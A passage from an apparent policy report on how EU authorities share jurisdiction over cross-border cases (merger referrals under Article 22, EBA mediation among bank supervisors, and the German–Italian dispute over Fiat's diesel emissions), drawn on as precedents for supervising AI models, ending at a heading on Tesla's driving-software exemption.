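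The Commission had until 19 September to accept the requests. The regulation allows 25 working days for this, so the first request probably arrived in mid-August, five months after Microsoft's announcement. The 15-day period for making a request evidently did not start when the deal became public. It took six months to reach the point of choosing a decision-maker, and the Commission spent most of that time establishing what the two companies had agreed. The short deadlines in Article 22 help only once the authorities know enough about a deal for those deadlines to start running.

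### The Illumina/Grail judgment

On 3 September, 16 days before that deadline, the Court of Justice ruled on a deal in a different industry. Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, had agreed to buy Grail, which was developing blood tests for cancer. The deal met no notification threshold anywhere in the EU. According to the law firm Willkie (2024), until 2021 the only states that had used Article 22 were those that could review a deal themselves or had no merger control at all. That year the Commission announced that it would accept requests from any state.

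The Commission changed its policy because of "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a small rival to stop it from becoming a serious competitor. The law firm Plesner explains that the target often has little or no turnover, so the deal can fall below thresholds based on sales. France made the first request under the new policy, and others including the Netherlands joined. The Commission accepted the case on 19 April 2021 and later blocked the deal. The General Court upheld the referral in July 2022. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022), this was the first judgment on using Article 22 for a deal that no state could review.

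The Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It held that a state with its own merger rules can't refer a deal that falls outside them. According to Willkie, the Court saw Article 22 as a way to replace several national reviews with one and to help states that have no merger control. It was not meant as a "corrective mechanism" for deals that don't meet the thresholds. The Court also said the Commission may not encourage national authorities to send it such cases, according to The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024).

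Critics who saw the Commission's policy as overreach had a good point about predictability. A company can check its turnover against published thresholds before it signs a contract, but it could not know whether one of 27 authorities would later refer an exempt deal to the Commission. The Commission's concern was also real, since a start-up with few sales may become an important competitor, especially in AI. The Court decided only what the existing regulation allowed and left any change in the thresholds to the EU's legislators.

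The ruling ended the Inflection case. The Dutch authority had no power to review deals below its national thresholds, so it withdrew its request, and the other six did the same. The Commission announced that it would take no decision.

Luxembourg is an exception to the new rule because it has no merger control. After a third party complained, its competition authority referred the brewer Brasserie Nationale's purchase of the drinks wholesaler Boissons Heintz to the Commission on 7 February 2024. The Commission accepted the request five weeks later. The companies argued that the request was late, according to Debevoise's *Post-Illumina/Grail* (2025), but the General Court rejected their case. The court confirmed that the Commission can in principle accept requests from Luxembourg, according to the European Commission's *Brasserie Nationale and Munhowen v Commission*. Luxembourg can therefore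 refer a small deal that the Netherlands can't, because the Netherlands has its own merger law.

### What Germany and Britain concluded

After the Commission dropped the Inflection case, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had to decide whether to review the deal itself. It studied the contracts and found that Microsoft had in effect taken over Inflection, which made the deal a merger under German law. German law also has a €400 million price threshold, designed for deals involving valuable companies with low sales. Oppenhoff's *Transfer of Employees May Already Be Subject to Merger Control* reports that the price exceeded this threshold, but that Inflection did too little business in Germany, so the Bundeskartellamt had no power to review the deal either. A case note from the University of Würzburg explains that Pi had too few German users.

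Britain had left the EU, so its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could review the deal whatever the Court of Justice said. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* rejects the argument that Microsoft had merely acquired "factors of production", which merger law does not cover. It treats the development team as the core of any business that builds models or chatbots, so hiring such a team may count as a merger even without other assets. But the CMA approved the deal after its first review because few people used Inflection's products, according to the law firm Noerr.

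The three authorities agreed about what Microsoft had done, but their laws allowed them to do different things about it. Only the British authority assessed whether the deal would harm competition. The Commission might well have approved the deal too, given how few people used Pi. But its approval would have shown other AI companies how EU law assesses such a deal. After the withdrawals, they had only the Commission's view that hiring a team can be a merger.

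### National call-in powers and Nvidia's challenge

After the judgment, states could still get around the problem by giving themselves the missing power. A "call-in" power lets an authority demand notification of a deal that falls below its normal thresholds but seems to threaten competition. The Dutch authority asked for one when it withdrew its Inflection request, partly so that it could again refer deals with effects across Europe. Cuatrecasas' *New judgment on referrals to the Commission* names Italy, Denmark and Sweden among the countries that had changed their laws in this way. Boyce (2026) reports in *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says* that nine EU countries had call-in powers by June 2026 and another 12 were due to get them.

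Italy soon used its power on an AI deal. Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips, had agreed to pay $700 million for Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software helps companies manage their AI computing. Run:ai had negligible revenue, so the deal met no ordinary threshold. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright says Italy can call in a deal that poses a concrete risk to competition if it meets one of the country's two turnover thresholds or if the companies' combined worldwide turnover is at least €5 billion. The companies then have 30 days to notify the deal or face a fine. The deal must also have a link to Italy, but research that might matter to the Italian market can be enough, according to a legal blog published by Wolters Kluwer.

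Italy called in the deal and referred it to the Commission, which accepted the request on 31 October 2024. According to EU Reporter, Nvidia notified the Commission of the deal on 15 November, and the Commission found no competition concerns in the European Economic Area. It approved the deal in December, less than two months after accepting the referral.

Nvidia nevertheless sued on 10 January 2025. The case cannot undo the approval, but it could limit the Commission's power over later deals, according to the policy database Digital Policy Alert. Nvidia argues that the Commission misread Article 22 and disregarded the Illumina/Grail judgment. It also says that Italy's request came too late and that the Commission breached principles including legal certainty and equal treatment.

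The dispute is about what it means for a state to be competent. The Commission can argue that Italian law gave Italy the power to review the deal, which is what the Court of Justice had required. Nvidia can answer that a discretionary power leaves companies as uncertain as the policy the Court struck down. Boyce (2026) reported in *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in* that the judges at the March 2026 hearing asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before the Italian courts. The question may suggest that they see the validity of the call-in as a matter for Italy, but judges' questions are a poor guide to their decisions. The General Court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

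If Nvidia wins, countries will keep their call-in powers but may be unable to refer the cases to the European Commission. Geoffrey Gray, a member of Ireland's competition authority, told a conference in June 2026 that several national authorities would then review the same deal at different times, which he called "a huge headache". The reform meant to restore referral would have increased the number of authorities involved. The number of cases might stay small, though. Gray said that nearly every country with the power, except Italy, had called in only one merger.

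### Microsoft and Activision: when neither authority can bind the other

Article 22 can bring together only the authorities of countries that accept EU law. In 2023 the Commission and Britain's CMA reached opposite decisions on Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard, the publisher of the *Call of Duty* games, for about $69 billion. Both worried about cloud gaming, in which people stream games over the internet. The CMA blocked the deal in April, but the Commission approved it in May after Microsoft promised to license Activision's games to competing streaming services in Europe for ten years.

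The two authorities largely agreed about the danger but disagreed about the remedy. Before Britain left the EU's merger system at the end of 2020, the Commission's decision would have settled the matter for British customers too. By 2023 no body had the power to choose between the two decisions. An American court refused in July to halt the deal, but the British ban remained in force.

To satisfy the CMA, Microsoft agreed that Ubisoft, a French games publisher, would get the rights to stream Activision's games outside the European Economic Area, including games released over the next 15 years. The CMA approved the revised deal in October, and Microsoft completed the purchase. A British objection had changed who could sell streaming rights in Brazil, Japan and the United States, without any vote or referral involving those countries.

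The stricter authority had this influence because Microsoft wanted one worldwide purchase and would not complete it in breach of a ban in an important market. A smaller country would have had less leverage. Unlike Microsoft, a model's developer can also withdraw the product from one country and keep selling it elsewhere, as OpenAI did for a month in Italy. But Microsoft could divide streaming rights by territory in a contract, and a change to the model itself may be much harder to divide that way.

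### Taking over an antitrust case

In antitrust cases, which concern cartels and companies that abuse a dominant position, the Commission does not need a referral. Under Article 11(6) of Regulation 1/2003, national authorities lose the power to apply the EU's antitrust rules to a case when the Commission opens formal proceedings on it. If a national authority is already working on the case, the Commission must consult it first but does not need its consent.

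This arrangement lets a national authority act as soon as it sees a problem, while the Commission can still step in if several authorities start to take conflicting approaches. It also suits conduct that continues and changes, because the Commission can take over at any stage. The disadvantage is that the Commission may take a case from an authority and then pursue it less vigorously. Article 22 offers more protection against that, because a state that prefers to keep its own review can decline to join.

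### A merger happens once

Merger referral works with such short deadlines because a merger is a single event. The companies describe a deal, an authority reviews it, and the decision normally stands. The Commission can revoke an approval if the approval rested on false information for which a company was responsible, or if the companies break a condition. It can't reopen the case merely because the market developed differently than it expected. Even so, merger assessments go out of date, so if a court annuls a decision, the Commission must examine the deal again "in the light of current market conditions".

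A model keeps changing after its release as the developer updates it and connects it to new tools, and as customers find uses that nobody tested. Suppose several countries refer a model to a central authority in March, the authority finds it safe in July, and an update in October makes the model much better at breaking into computers. The July decision would be of little use in judging whether the new version is safe. If each major update needed a new referral, authorities could spend much of their time deciding which of them should review it. If one referral covered all later versions, the states would permanently give up their power over the product because of a judgement they had made in three weeks about its first version.

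The timing also differs, because companies normally can't complete a large merger until the Commission approves it. The market therefore stays as it was while the authorities decide which of them should review the deal, whereas an AI model may already have millions of users by that point. The Inflection deal was closer to the AI case than most mergers are, because the staff had moved to Microsoft months before any member state asked the Commission to review it. Under Article 22, the ban on completing a deal covers only the steps the companies have not yet taken when they learn of such a request.

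## Banks: colleges of supervisors and the Romanian dispute of 2018

Regulators have to keep reviewing a bank because its loans, depositors and businesses keep changing. While a banking group operates in several EU countries, the law therefore requires its regulators to form a college of supervisors, a standing group that exchanges information and must try to make the main decisions jointly within a fixed time. If they can't agree, one of them can ask the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates national bank regulators, to mediate and, if that fails, to decide for them. Some proposals for supervising frontier AI would copy this system.

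The EBA's *Mediation* page lists only two binding decisions since the agency began work in 2011. One, in 2018, concerned a dispute between Romania's central bank and an EU body over what to do if either of two banking groups failed. The other, in 2023, concerned payments between a Spanish and a Belgian deposit guarantee fund.

### Who sits in a college

A cross-border banking group usually has a parent bank in one country and subsidiaries in others. Each subsidiary is a separate company with its own licence, so the host authority in its country can set requirements for it. The home authority supervises the parent and the group as a whole.

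Home and host authorities want much the same thing while the group is healthy, but their interests diverge over where the group should keep its money. A home authority would usually like the parent to be able to move funds to whichever part of the group is losing money. A host authority wants enough money to stay in the local subsidiary to protect local depositors if the parent fails. Money that has to stay in a Romanian subsidiary can't be used to cover losses elsewhere in the group.

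A large banking group has two colleges. The supervisory college deals with the bank while it is running normally, and the resolution college plans for its failure. Resolution is an orderly procedure in which the authorities keep a failing bank's essential services going and try to make investors bear the losses instead of taxpayers.

The home country's resolution authority runs the resolution college. According to EBA (2018), in a report on how these colleges worked in 2017, the other members are:

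- the resolution authorities of EU countries where the group has a subsidiary or a significant branch (an office of the bank without a licence of its own)
- the bank supervisors from the same countries
- the responsible ministries
- the EBA, which has no vote

The members generally decide by agreement, so a majority of hosts can't outvote the home authority. The home authority collects information from the bank and must send it to the other members well before each meeting. The bank's managers often attend and answer questions.

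The home authority therefore has a good deal of influence over what the hosts know. In 2016 home authorities dominated the discussions, and the EBA traced some strong disagreements to a lack of contact before meetings. By 2017 most home authorities were talking to the hosts individually beforehand, and the hosts asked harder questions. However, in nine of the 13 European groups whose colleges the EBA followed closely, the home authority had failed to circulate minutes, which can leave authorities with different ideas of what they agreed.

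### Joint decisions and what happens without one

The supervisory college must try to agree on the group's capital (the owners' money available to absorb losses) and its liquidity (cash and assets it can sell quickly). It must also try to agree on whether the bank's recovery plan, its own plan for surviving a crisis, is good enough. The resolution college has three joint decisions of its own, and the law requires its members to "do everything within their power" to reach them.

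The European Commission set out the deadlines for the resolution college in a November 2017 review of the EBA's mediation powers, which EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2017)661* (2017) reproduces.

| Joint decision | Time to agree | What an authority could refer to the EBA |
|---|---|---|
| The group's resolution plan | Four months after the members receive the necessary information | The whole plan, unless an authority considers that the dispute touches its country's public finances |
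| Measures to remove obstacles to resolution | Four months after the parent bank comments, or after its time to comment runs out | Only certain structural measures, such as changing the group's legal or operational structure |
| The minimum amount of capital and debt that must be available to absorb losses | Four months | The minimum for the group or for a subsidiary |

If the four months pass without an agreement or a referral, the home authority decides for the group and each host authority decides for the subsidiary in its own country. Capital and liquidity decisions follow the same pattern. The bank always has requirements to meet, but the authorities' plans for it may contradict each other. For example, the home authority's plan might rely on selling the whole group to one buyer, while a host authority's plan calls for selling the local subsidiary separately.

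An authority can prevent this by referring the dispute to the EBA before the four months end. The other authorities must then defer their decisions, and the EBA has one month to decide. If the members received the information on 1 March and one of them referred the dispute on 30 June, the EBA's decision would be due by the end of July.

The home authority also has a procedural advantage. Under *Chapter VI Resolution Colleges*, part of a 2016 EU regulation, the authorities agree on a timetable before starting work on a resolution plan. If they can't agree, the home authority sets the timetable after considering the others' views.

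### Binding mediation under Article 19

Article 19 of the EBA's founding regulation lets the agency settle disputes between authorities. EBA's *Decision on Settlement of Disagreements Rules of Procedure* (2020), which the agency amended in 2021, sets out most of the steps:

1. An authority that objects to what another has done, plans to do or has failed to do asks the EBA for help.
2. The EBA's Chairperson checks that the case falls within Article 19, and must refuse requests that are unsubstantiated or abusive.
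3. The Chairperson sets a time limit for conciliation and acts as the mediator. The parties may have to provide information and attend meetings.
4. If they don't settle, the Chairperson can propose an independent panel, which the EBA's Board of Supervisors appoints. Panel members can't represent either party, have an interest in the dispute or have direct links to the authorities involved.
5. The panel hears from the parties and any experts it needs. It tells the parties what it intends to propose and gives them a deadline for comments.
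6. The panel sends its proposal to the Board of Supervisors, where the heads of the national bank supervisors have the votes. The Board makes the final decision.

The EBA can also start a case itself, but only where the relevant banking law allows it. Where that law also requires a joint decision, a missed deadline is enough to establish a disagreement, according to Better Regulation's *Article 19 Settlement of disagreements between competent authorities in cross-border situations*.

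Authorities may hesitate to offer a compromise if they fear that it will be used against them later. The EBA's rules therefore let the Chairperson report to the panel on the conciliation only if the parties agree. At the EU's securities regulator, by contrast, the same panel mediates and then considers whether to propose a binding decision, as ESMA's *Mediation* explains.

The rules of procedure set no majority for the panel's own vote, but any dissenting view must go to the Board of Supervisors with the proposal. A 2013 amendment to the founding regulation introduced a double majority for the Board's decisions, which needed a majority of votes from countries in the banking union (mainly euro-area countries with common bank supervision) and a majority from countries outside it. In 2018 there were 19 countries inside and nine outside, so the members inside could otherwise have outvoted the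 rest in any dispute between the two groups, such as Romania's.

If an authority ignores a decision, the EBA can order the bank itself to comply, but only if the authority's failure means that the bank is breaking a rule that applies to it directly. If the decision only tells authorities how to do their own work, the bank has nothing to comply with. The EBA can then monitor and report, but someone would have to go to court to enforce the decision.

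A 2019 reform of the EU's financial agencies changed the procedure. Panels had consisted of voting members of the Board, which excluded the European Central Bank (ECB), the resolution authorities and anyone else without a vote. The Commission had proposed abolishing panels, but the reform kept them and made them independent, and the EBA now recruits members through an open call. The reform also requires authorities to notify the EBA when they miss a deadline for agreement. In 2021 the EBA added rules on secrecy and lobbying, under which Board members must report any attempt to influence them.

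### The Romanian dispute

The first binding decision concerned a dispute between the National Bank of Romania and the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that plans for the failure of large banks in the banking union. Romania is outside the banking union, but banks from inside it own subsidiaries there. The two authorities could not agree on resolution plans for two banking groups, so the National Bank of Romania asked for mediation. Conciliation failed, and EBA (2018) announced the binding decision on 18 June.

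The EBA published only a redacted version of the decision, which does not show which plan each authority wanted. Authorities in such cases usually choose between two strategies, which EU law recognises and EU Monitor describes. Under a "single point of entry", the authorities put only one company, normally the parent, through resolution. The parent absorbs the subsidiaries' losses, and the subsidiaries stay open. Under "multiple points of entry", the authorities can resolve several parts of the group separately.

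A home authority may prefer a single point of entry because it keeps the group together and gives one authority control. Under that strategy, a host authority has to trust that the parent will have the money and that the home authority will send it. If either proves false, the host has a failing bank and no plan of its own. The Romanian dispute may have been about a similar concern, since the EBA's orders concerned whether the preferred strategy would work.

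The EBA ordered the two authorities to examine more closely whether they could resolve each group. They had to assess whether the possible obstacles they had already identified were serious enough to matter. If they concluded that the preferred strategy was not "feasible and credible", they had to consider alternatives. A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Mediates Disagreement on Two Cross-Border Banking Groups' Resolution Plans* (2018) adds that any plan either authority adopted had to contain these assessments. The authorities had to report to the EBA after one month and then every quarter.

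In practice, the EBA told the two authorities to collect more evidence and make the disputed judgement again. It did not choose a strategy or decide whether the obstacles were serious. It called its decision a "framework" within which the authorities could decide on their next steps.

The EBA had good reasons for this restraint. Identifying a serious obstacle suspends work on the group plan and gives the bank four months to propose a remedy. If the authorities had not yet done the analysis, the EBA could hardly do it for them in the month the law allows. The European Data Protection Board was in a similar position when it found gaps in the Irish regulator's files on Meta. It could not rule on facts that nobody had established, so it ordered new investigations.

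However, the decision left the two authorities free to disagree again after doing the extra work. The EBA's list shows no further binding decision between them. The public record doesn't show whether they reached an agreement or one of them gave up.

The general rules now address alternative strategies. EBA's *Final Report on RTS on Resolution Plans, Resolvability Assessments and Resolution Colleges* (2026) requires authorities to explain better why they chose a strategy and to identify variants of it. The Council of the European Union (2026) lists feasibility and credibility among the points that plans must address under the revised rules. If all plans contain this analysis, authorities in a later dispute could start with the evidence that was missing in 2018.

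### The Spanish and Belgian deposit funds

The 2023 dispute was much smaller, and the EBA settled it completely. Deposit guarantee funds repay savers when a bank fails, and banks pay for them through regular contributions. On 5 March 2021 a bank left the Belgian fund because it had merged into a Spanish bank, and the Spanish fund took on the risk of repaying its depositors. Under EU law, the Belgian fund had to give the Spanish fund the contributions the bank had "paid during the 12 months preceding the end of the membership".

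The Belgian fund transferred the contribution for 2020, which the bank had paid that July. It kept the contribution for 2021, which had become due on 1 January but which the bank's Spanish successor paid only in June, after the merger. The Spanish fund wanted both. The positions, as set out in EBA's *Decision on the Settlement of a Disagreement on the Transfer of Contributions* (2023), come to these amounts:

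| | 2020 contribution (€329,898) | 2021 contribution (€777,114) | Total for the Spanish fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian fund's position | Spain receives it | Belgium keeps it | €329,898 |
| Spanish fund's position | Spain receives it | Spain receives it | €1,107,011 |
| EBA's decision | Spain returns it | Spain receives it | €777,114 |

After subtracting the money that Spain had to return, Belgium owed €447,216.

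The directive's wording favoured the Belgian fund, because the 2021 contribution was paid only after the merger. The EBA answered that the period a contribution covers matters more than the date of payment, because otherwise a country could keep the money by sending its invoices later in the year. The EBA also reasoned that a bank owes nothing to a fund it has left, so if the 2021 payment did not belong to the bank's last year of membership, Belgium should never have collected it.

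The Spanish fund also disagreed, because the directive does not expressly limit the transfer to one year's contribution. The EBA thus adopted a reading that neither party had proposed. The Belgian fund objected that this reading created legal uncertainty and contradicted Belgian law. By this stage the EBA was interpreting EU law rather than looking for a figure both sides could accept, as a mediator would have, and it said its solution should fit similar cases as far as possible.

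The EBA also found that neither fund seemed to have noticed the merger until nearly a year after it happened. It ordered both to review how they learn about such changes and to make a plan to improve. The Spanish fund complained that this went beyond the dispute it had brought. The EBA said it would check progress every quarter until the funds had completed their plans (EBA, 2023).

The case took seven months, from the request on 28 December 2022 to the decision on 26 July 2023. Conciliation ended on 7 March, and the Board of Supervisors then took 11 weeks to approve a panel. The panel and the Board took another nine weeks to hear the parties and decide, so a standing panel would have saved more time than a faster hearing.

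Belgium had until 27 August to pay. Either fund could appeal to the Board of Appeal of the EU's financial agencies within three months, but the payment would still be due during an appeal unless the board suspended it.

Both disputes went to binding mediation, but only the 2023 one got a final answer to the original question. The EBA could give that answer because the parties agreed on the sums and disagreed about the meaning of one sentence in a rule. In the 2018 dispute, the authorities had to predict how a banking group would behave as it failed.

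### Why there are so few binding decisions

The Commission's 2017 review offers the most favourable explanation. By then authorities had asked the EBA for mediation in nine cases, six non-binding and three binding, and all nine ended in agreement. The Commission concluded that mediation could be "an effective tool to incentivise joint decisions", but admitted that its experience was limited. On this view, authorities settle because they know that the EBA will otherwise decide for them, so it is a sign of success that the EBA has made few decisions.

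The nine cases give some support to this explanation, but only three began with a request that could have led to a binding decision. In one of those three, the authority withdrew its request and resubmitted it as a request for non-binding help, evidently because it preferred a mediator who could not impose a result. The cases also do not show how many disputes never reached the EBA, and nine requests in almost seven years is few for a system that requires joint decisions about every large cross-border group.

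Authorities have reasons not to take a disagreement to the EBA. A host that fails to reach an agreement can still decide for its own subsidiary. If it goes to the EBA, it gives up that power and may have to carry out a plan it dislikes. The home authority faces the same choice about the group. Both may prefer separate decisions to the risk of losing, even though the bank then has to satisfy both. Another reason is that they have to work together again the following year.

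The law made requests even less attractive. The Commission's review found that the EBA could not intervene in disputes about resolution on its own initiative, and that an authority could block binding mediation over a resolution plan by declaring that the matter might affect its country's public finances. The authority made that assessment itself. The failure of a large bank can almost always cost the state money, so an authority that wanted to block mediation could usually justify doing so.

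A joint decision can also leave important questions open. Most of the colleges that the EBA followed in 2017 reached joint decisions on their resolution plans, but according to the EBA, most of the plans still needed work on essential points such as how a failing bank would obtain funding. For some groups, the authorities had agreed how much loss-absorbing money the group as a whole would hold, but not how much each subsidiary would hold. Home and host interests conflict most on the subsidiaries' share, and members of a college may have found it easy to agree because they had postponed that question.

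The record since 2019 suggests that legal obstacles were only part of the problem. The reform gave the EBA independent panels and obliged authorities to report missed deadlines, yet the only binding decision since then began with an ordinary request from one deposit fund. The threat of a decision probably helps once a dispute has reached the EBA, but there is much weaker evidence that it disciplines authorities that never go there. The EBA can't name the parties in its reports on successful conciliations without their consent, so outsiders have no good way to check.

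Another, simpler reason for the small number of disputes is that central bodies have made most decisions about large euro-area banks since 2014, so many authorities that might have disagreed no longer decide separately.

### Why the euro area moved to central supervision

The financial crisis of 2008 showed how quickly cooperation between national authorities could end. Fortis, a large Belgian-Dutch bank, ran short of money that September. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to rescue it together, but within a week the Dutch state had bought the Dutch operations, and the group broke up along national lines. Each government answered to its own taxpayers, and no higher authority could make them keep the bank whole.

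The debt crisis that followed gave the euro area a second reason to centralise supervision. Governments that rescued their banks took on debts that investors doubted they could repay, and the banks held large amounts of those governments' bonds. Countries with sounder finances were reluctant to help pay for bank rescues elsewhere while national supervisors remained in charge. In 2012 euro-area leaders agreed to create a common supervisor. The ECB began supervising banks in that role in November 2014. It now directly supervises more than a hundred of the largest banking groups and oversees national authorities' supervision of smaller banks.

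The EU then created the Single Resolution Board to deal with failing banks. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union (2014) referred to a loss of confidence in other countries' banking systems and the lack of unified decision-making in the preamble to the board's founding regulation. A college could not fully solve either problem, because its members still answered to separate governments.

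In 2008 the EBA did not exist, and the authorities had no resolution plans or binding mediation, so Fortis is not a fair test of today's colleges. But the later reforms did not remove the underlying conflict. Singh (2020) argues that cooperation in cross-border banking still depends on national interests, which central decision-making can only partly offset. Mediation is least available when public money is at stake, which is also when authorities are most likely to disagree.

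The process is also too slow for a crisis. Four months for a joint decision and one for the EBA may be reasonable for a plan, but a bank can lose its deposits in a few days. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused a run on Sberbank Europe, an Austrian bank with a Russian owner, the Single Resolution Board, which acts for all the countries in the banking union, arranged the sale of the bank's Croatian and Slovenian subsidiaries within days. The Czech Republic and Hungary were outside the union, so their own authorities dealt with the subsidiaries there and closed them.

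Colleges are still needed for banks that operate across the banking union's border, which is where the Romanian dispute arose. They are weakest for banks with a parent outside the EU. In 2017 the EBA knew of six resolution colleges for such banks. They met mostly by conference call, and none took a formal joint decision. The main planning for these banks took place in separate crisis management groups, where the parent's home authority meets the most important host authorities under international guidance. Article 19 can't bind members of these groups that are outside the EU's system.

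## Cars: Germany's dispute with Italy over Fiat's emissions

EU vehicle law lets one national authority decide for every member state, whereas supervisors in a banking college try to agree before any of them decides. A carmaker takes a new model to the approval authority of a single member state, which checks it against EU technical rules and issues a type-approval, a certificate that covers every car built to that design. Under mutual recognition, the other member states must then let dealers sell the car and owners register it. Manufacturers avoid separate tests in each country, but Germany has to accept cars based on tests that Italian officials supervised.

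In 2016 Germany repeated some of those tests and disputed the results.

### What Germany found in the Fiat 500X

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during it. Several countries then retested diesels on the road. Nearly all recent models exceeded the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, some more than tenfold, according to a February 2019 review by the European Court of Auditors.

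The cars that Germany examined included the Fiat 500X, which Italy had approved. In May 2016, Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority said that the engine software switched off the exhaust treatment after 22 minutes, according to Autocar Pro's *Fiat Chrysler denies accusations of emissions cheat device*. The official laboratory test lasted about 20 minutes, so the car could pass it and then run with the treatment off. Fiat Chrysler denied using a cheat device.

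EU law banned "defeat devices", which weaken emission controls in normal driving, but made an exception for those needed to protect the engine from damage and keep the car safe to drive. The dispute was therefore partly factual, about what the software did, and partly legal, about whether the exception covered it.

Italy's Ministry of Infrastructure and Transport said on 16 January 2017 that its tests had found no defeat devices of the kind Germany alleged, according to Fortune's *Italy Rejects Emissions Allegations Against Fiat Chrysler* (2017). That evening the minister, Graziano Delrio, said on television that Italy's approval authority had "established the regularity of the device", as the ministry's *Delrio, FCA emissions case* (2017) records.

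The first answer was that there was no device, and the second was that there was one but it was lawful. The ministry's final report that March fits the second better. Autovista24's *FCA cleared as Italian diesel probe finds no defeat devices* (2017) quotes the report as finding "no defeat devices not permitted" under EU rules. Italy was probably relying on the engine-protection exception, but Delrio did not explain why an engine would need protection after 22 minutes of driving and not before.

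There were also doubts about the Italian tests. The campaign group Transport & Environment (2017) obtained an earlier version of the report on them and found that Italy had tested Fiats in the company's own laboratories and exempted some from the more demanding tests. Autovista24 confirms that Italy at first let the company skip tests, but adds that the final report on 18 vehicles included those tests.

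### Mediation without a power to decide

In September 2016, Germany asked the European Commission to mediate. A 2007 directive then in force required the two countries to try to settle their dispute and allowed the Commission to hold consultations to help them. The Commission studied the German test results and what it called "extensive technical information" from Italy, according to *Car emissions*, its press release of 17 May 2017. By January 2017 it had repeatedly asked Italy for more information, according to ANSA's *Berlin wants 500, Doblò, Jeep-Renegade FCA recalls* (2017).

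The Commission's only threat was an infringement procedure, a legal action against a member state for breaking EU law. That procedure can end at the Court of Justice, but it targets the government and does nothing directly about the cars. The Commission could not withdraw the Italian approval, order a recall or rule on which country was right.

Relations between the two countries deteriorated during the mediation. Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, publicly called for recalls, and Delrio replied that a sovereign country could not accept orders.

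The mediation ended on 14 March 2017 with an agreement on the "need to take measures" (ANSA, 2017). According to EUobserver's *Much remains unclear after German-Italian spat on Fiat*, the agreement meant that Fiat would reduce nitrogen oxide emissions from the two-litre diesel 500X, and that Italy had given Germany enough information about a service campaign for the cars. Nobody said whether Germany still believed its accusation or whether Italy had conceded anything.

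Delrio later told the Commission that Fiat had started a voluntary campaign in February 2016, well before Germany sent Italy its results, according to Energy Live News' *Italy faces EU legal action over Fiat Chrysler emissions* (2017). If this was the same campaign, the mediation mostly informed Germany about repairs already under way.

### The infringement case against Italy

The Commission had reserved the right to act against Italy. Two months later, on 17 May 2017, it sent Italy a letter of formal notice, the first step in an infringement procedure, although Italy had asked that day for a postponement (DW's *Brussels acts on Italy's failure to probe Fiat* (2017)). The Commission was concerned that Fiat Chrysler had not sufficiently justified the technical need for the device, and it asked whether Italy had failed in its duty to act.

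The Commission had already opened similar cases against the countries that had approved Volkswagen's cars but had not penalised the company. Germany was one of those countries, so it was accusing Italy of leniency while facing the same charge over its own largest carmaker.

The case against Italy appears never to have reached a judgment. In 2019 the Court of Auditors listed it among the procedures the Commission had opened, but gave no outcome. The court also found that no member state had penalised any manufacturer for breaking type-approval rules, although at least three had fined companies under commercial or consumer law.

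The Court of Justice answered the legal question in December 2020, in a French case about another manufacturer. It ruled that preventing an engine from ageing or clogging up does not justify a defeat device. Only an immediate risk of damage that makes the car dangerous to drive can justify one. The ruling came more than four years after the German findings on the 500X.

### What the 2018 regulation changed

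The EU replaced the 2007 directive with Regulation 2018/858, which took effect in September 2020. It kept mutual recognition but reduced the other countries' dependence on the authority that grants an approval. The text on EUR-Lex (2024) contains these main changes:

- The Commission must test vehicles itself, at its own expense. If it hires a laboratory, it can't use the one that carried out the original approval test.
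- If a vehicle fails, the Commission must start a procedure that can lead to a recall across the EU. The Court of Auditors adds that it can suspend or withdraw an approval and penalise the manufacturer.
- Each country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations, and at least five a year. A country with two million registrations has to test 50.
- Manufacturers must give the Commission all the settings it needs to repeat the approval test exactly. National market surveillance authorities can demand access to software and algorithms.
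- The Commission must normally assess each approval authority once every five years, including a random sample of the approvals it has granted.

Under these rules the Commission could have obtained a 500X, driven it for longer than 20 minutes and acted against the car without Italy's consent. The checks on approval authorities are weaker. A visit to an authority normally lasts no more than two days and never more than three, which is short for one that issues thousands of approvals a year. A new forum of national authorities can discuss disagreements and adopt recommendations by majority, but these are only advisory.

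The EU also changed the test, which may have mattered more than the new powers. From 2017 it introduced tests on public roads, and it required manufacturers to declare how their software controls emissions. Diesels approved under the previous two standards had emitted an average of about 800 and 450 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, according to the Court of Auditors. By November 2018, almost two years before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, 463 types of diesel car on sale in Germany had met the new limit of 168 milligrams on the road.

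### Article 39 and Tesla's driving software

A regulation can set tests only for technology that its drafters foresaw, so Article 39 of the 2018 regulation deals with technology that the existing rules don't allow. In 2026 it led to a dispute about AI, over Tesla's supervised driving software. The software can steer, brake and change lanes in city traffic while the driver watches the road. The driver remains responsible and must be ready to take the wheel at once. Tesla used to call the software Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving.

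The software does not fully meet the United Nations rule for such systems, UN Regulation 171, so Tesla needed an exemption. Article 39 works as follows:

1. The manufacturer explains why its technology conflicts with a rule and presents test results to prove that it is at least as safe as the rule requires.
2. The national authority can grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country. It must send the evidence to the Commission and the other member states.
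3. Any other country may accept the approval for its own territory by informing the first authority in writing. It may also simply wait.
4. The Commission drafts a decision, and the member states vote on it in a committee. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65 percent of the EU's population.
5. If the Commission authorises the technology, the approval is valid throughout the EU for at least 36 months. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later.

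This reverses the usual default. Germany had to accept the Fiat 500X unless it could prove something wrong with it, but no country has to accept Tesla's software before the vote. The AI Act's safeguard procedure uses a third default: one country's restriction extends to the others unless one of them objects.

Manufacturers had used Article 39 before. Ford obtained an exemption for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, according to the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. Tesla's software covers far more kinds of road.

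### The Dutch evidence

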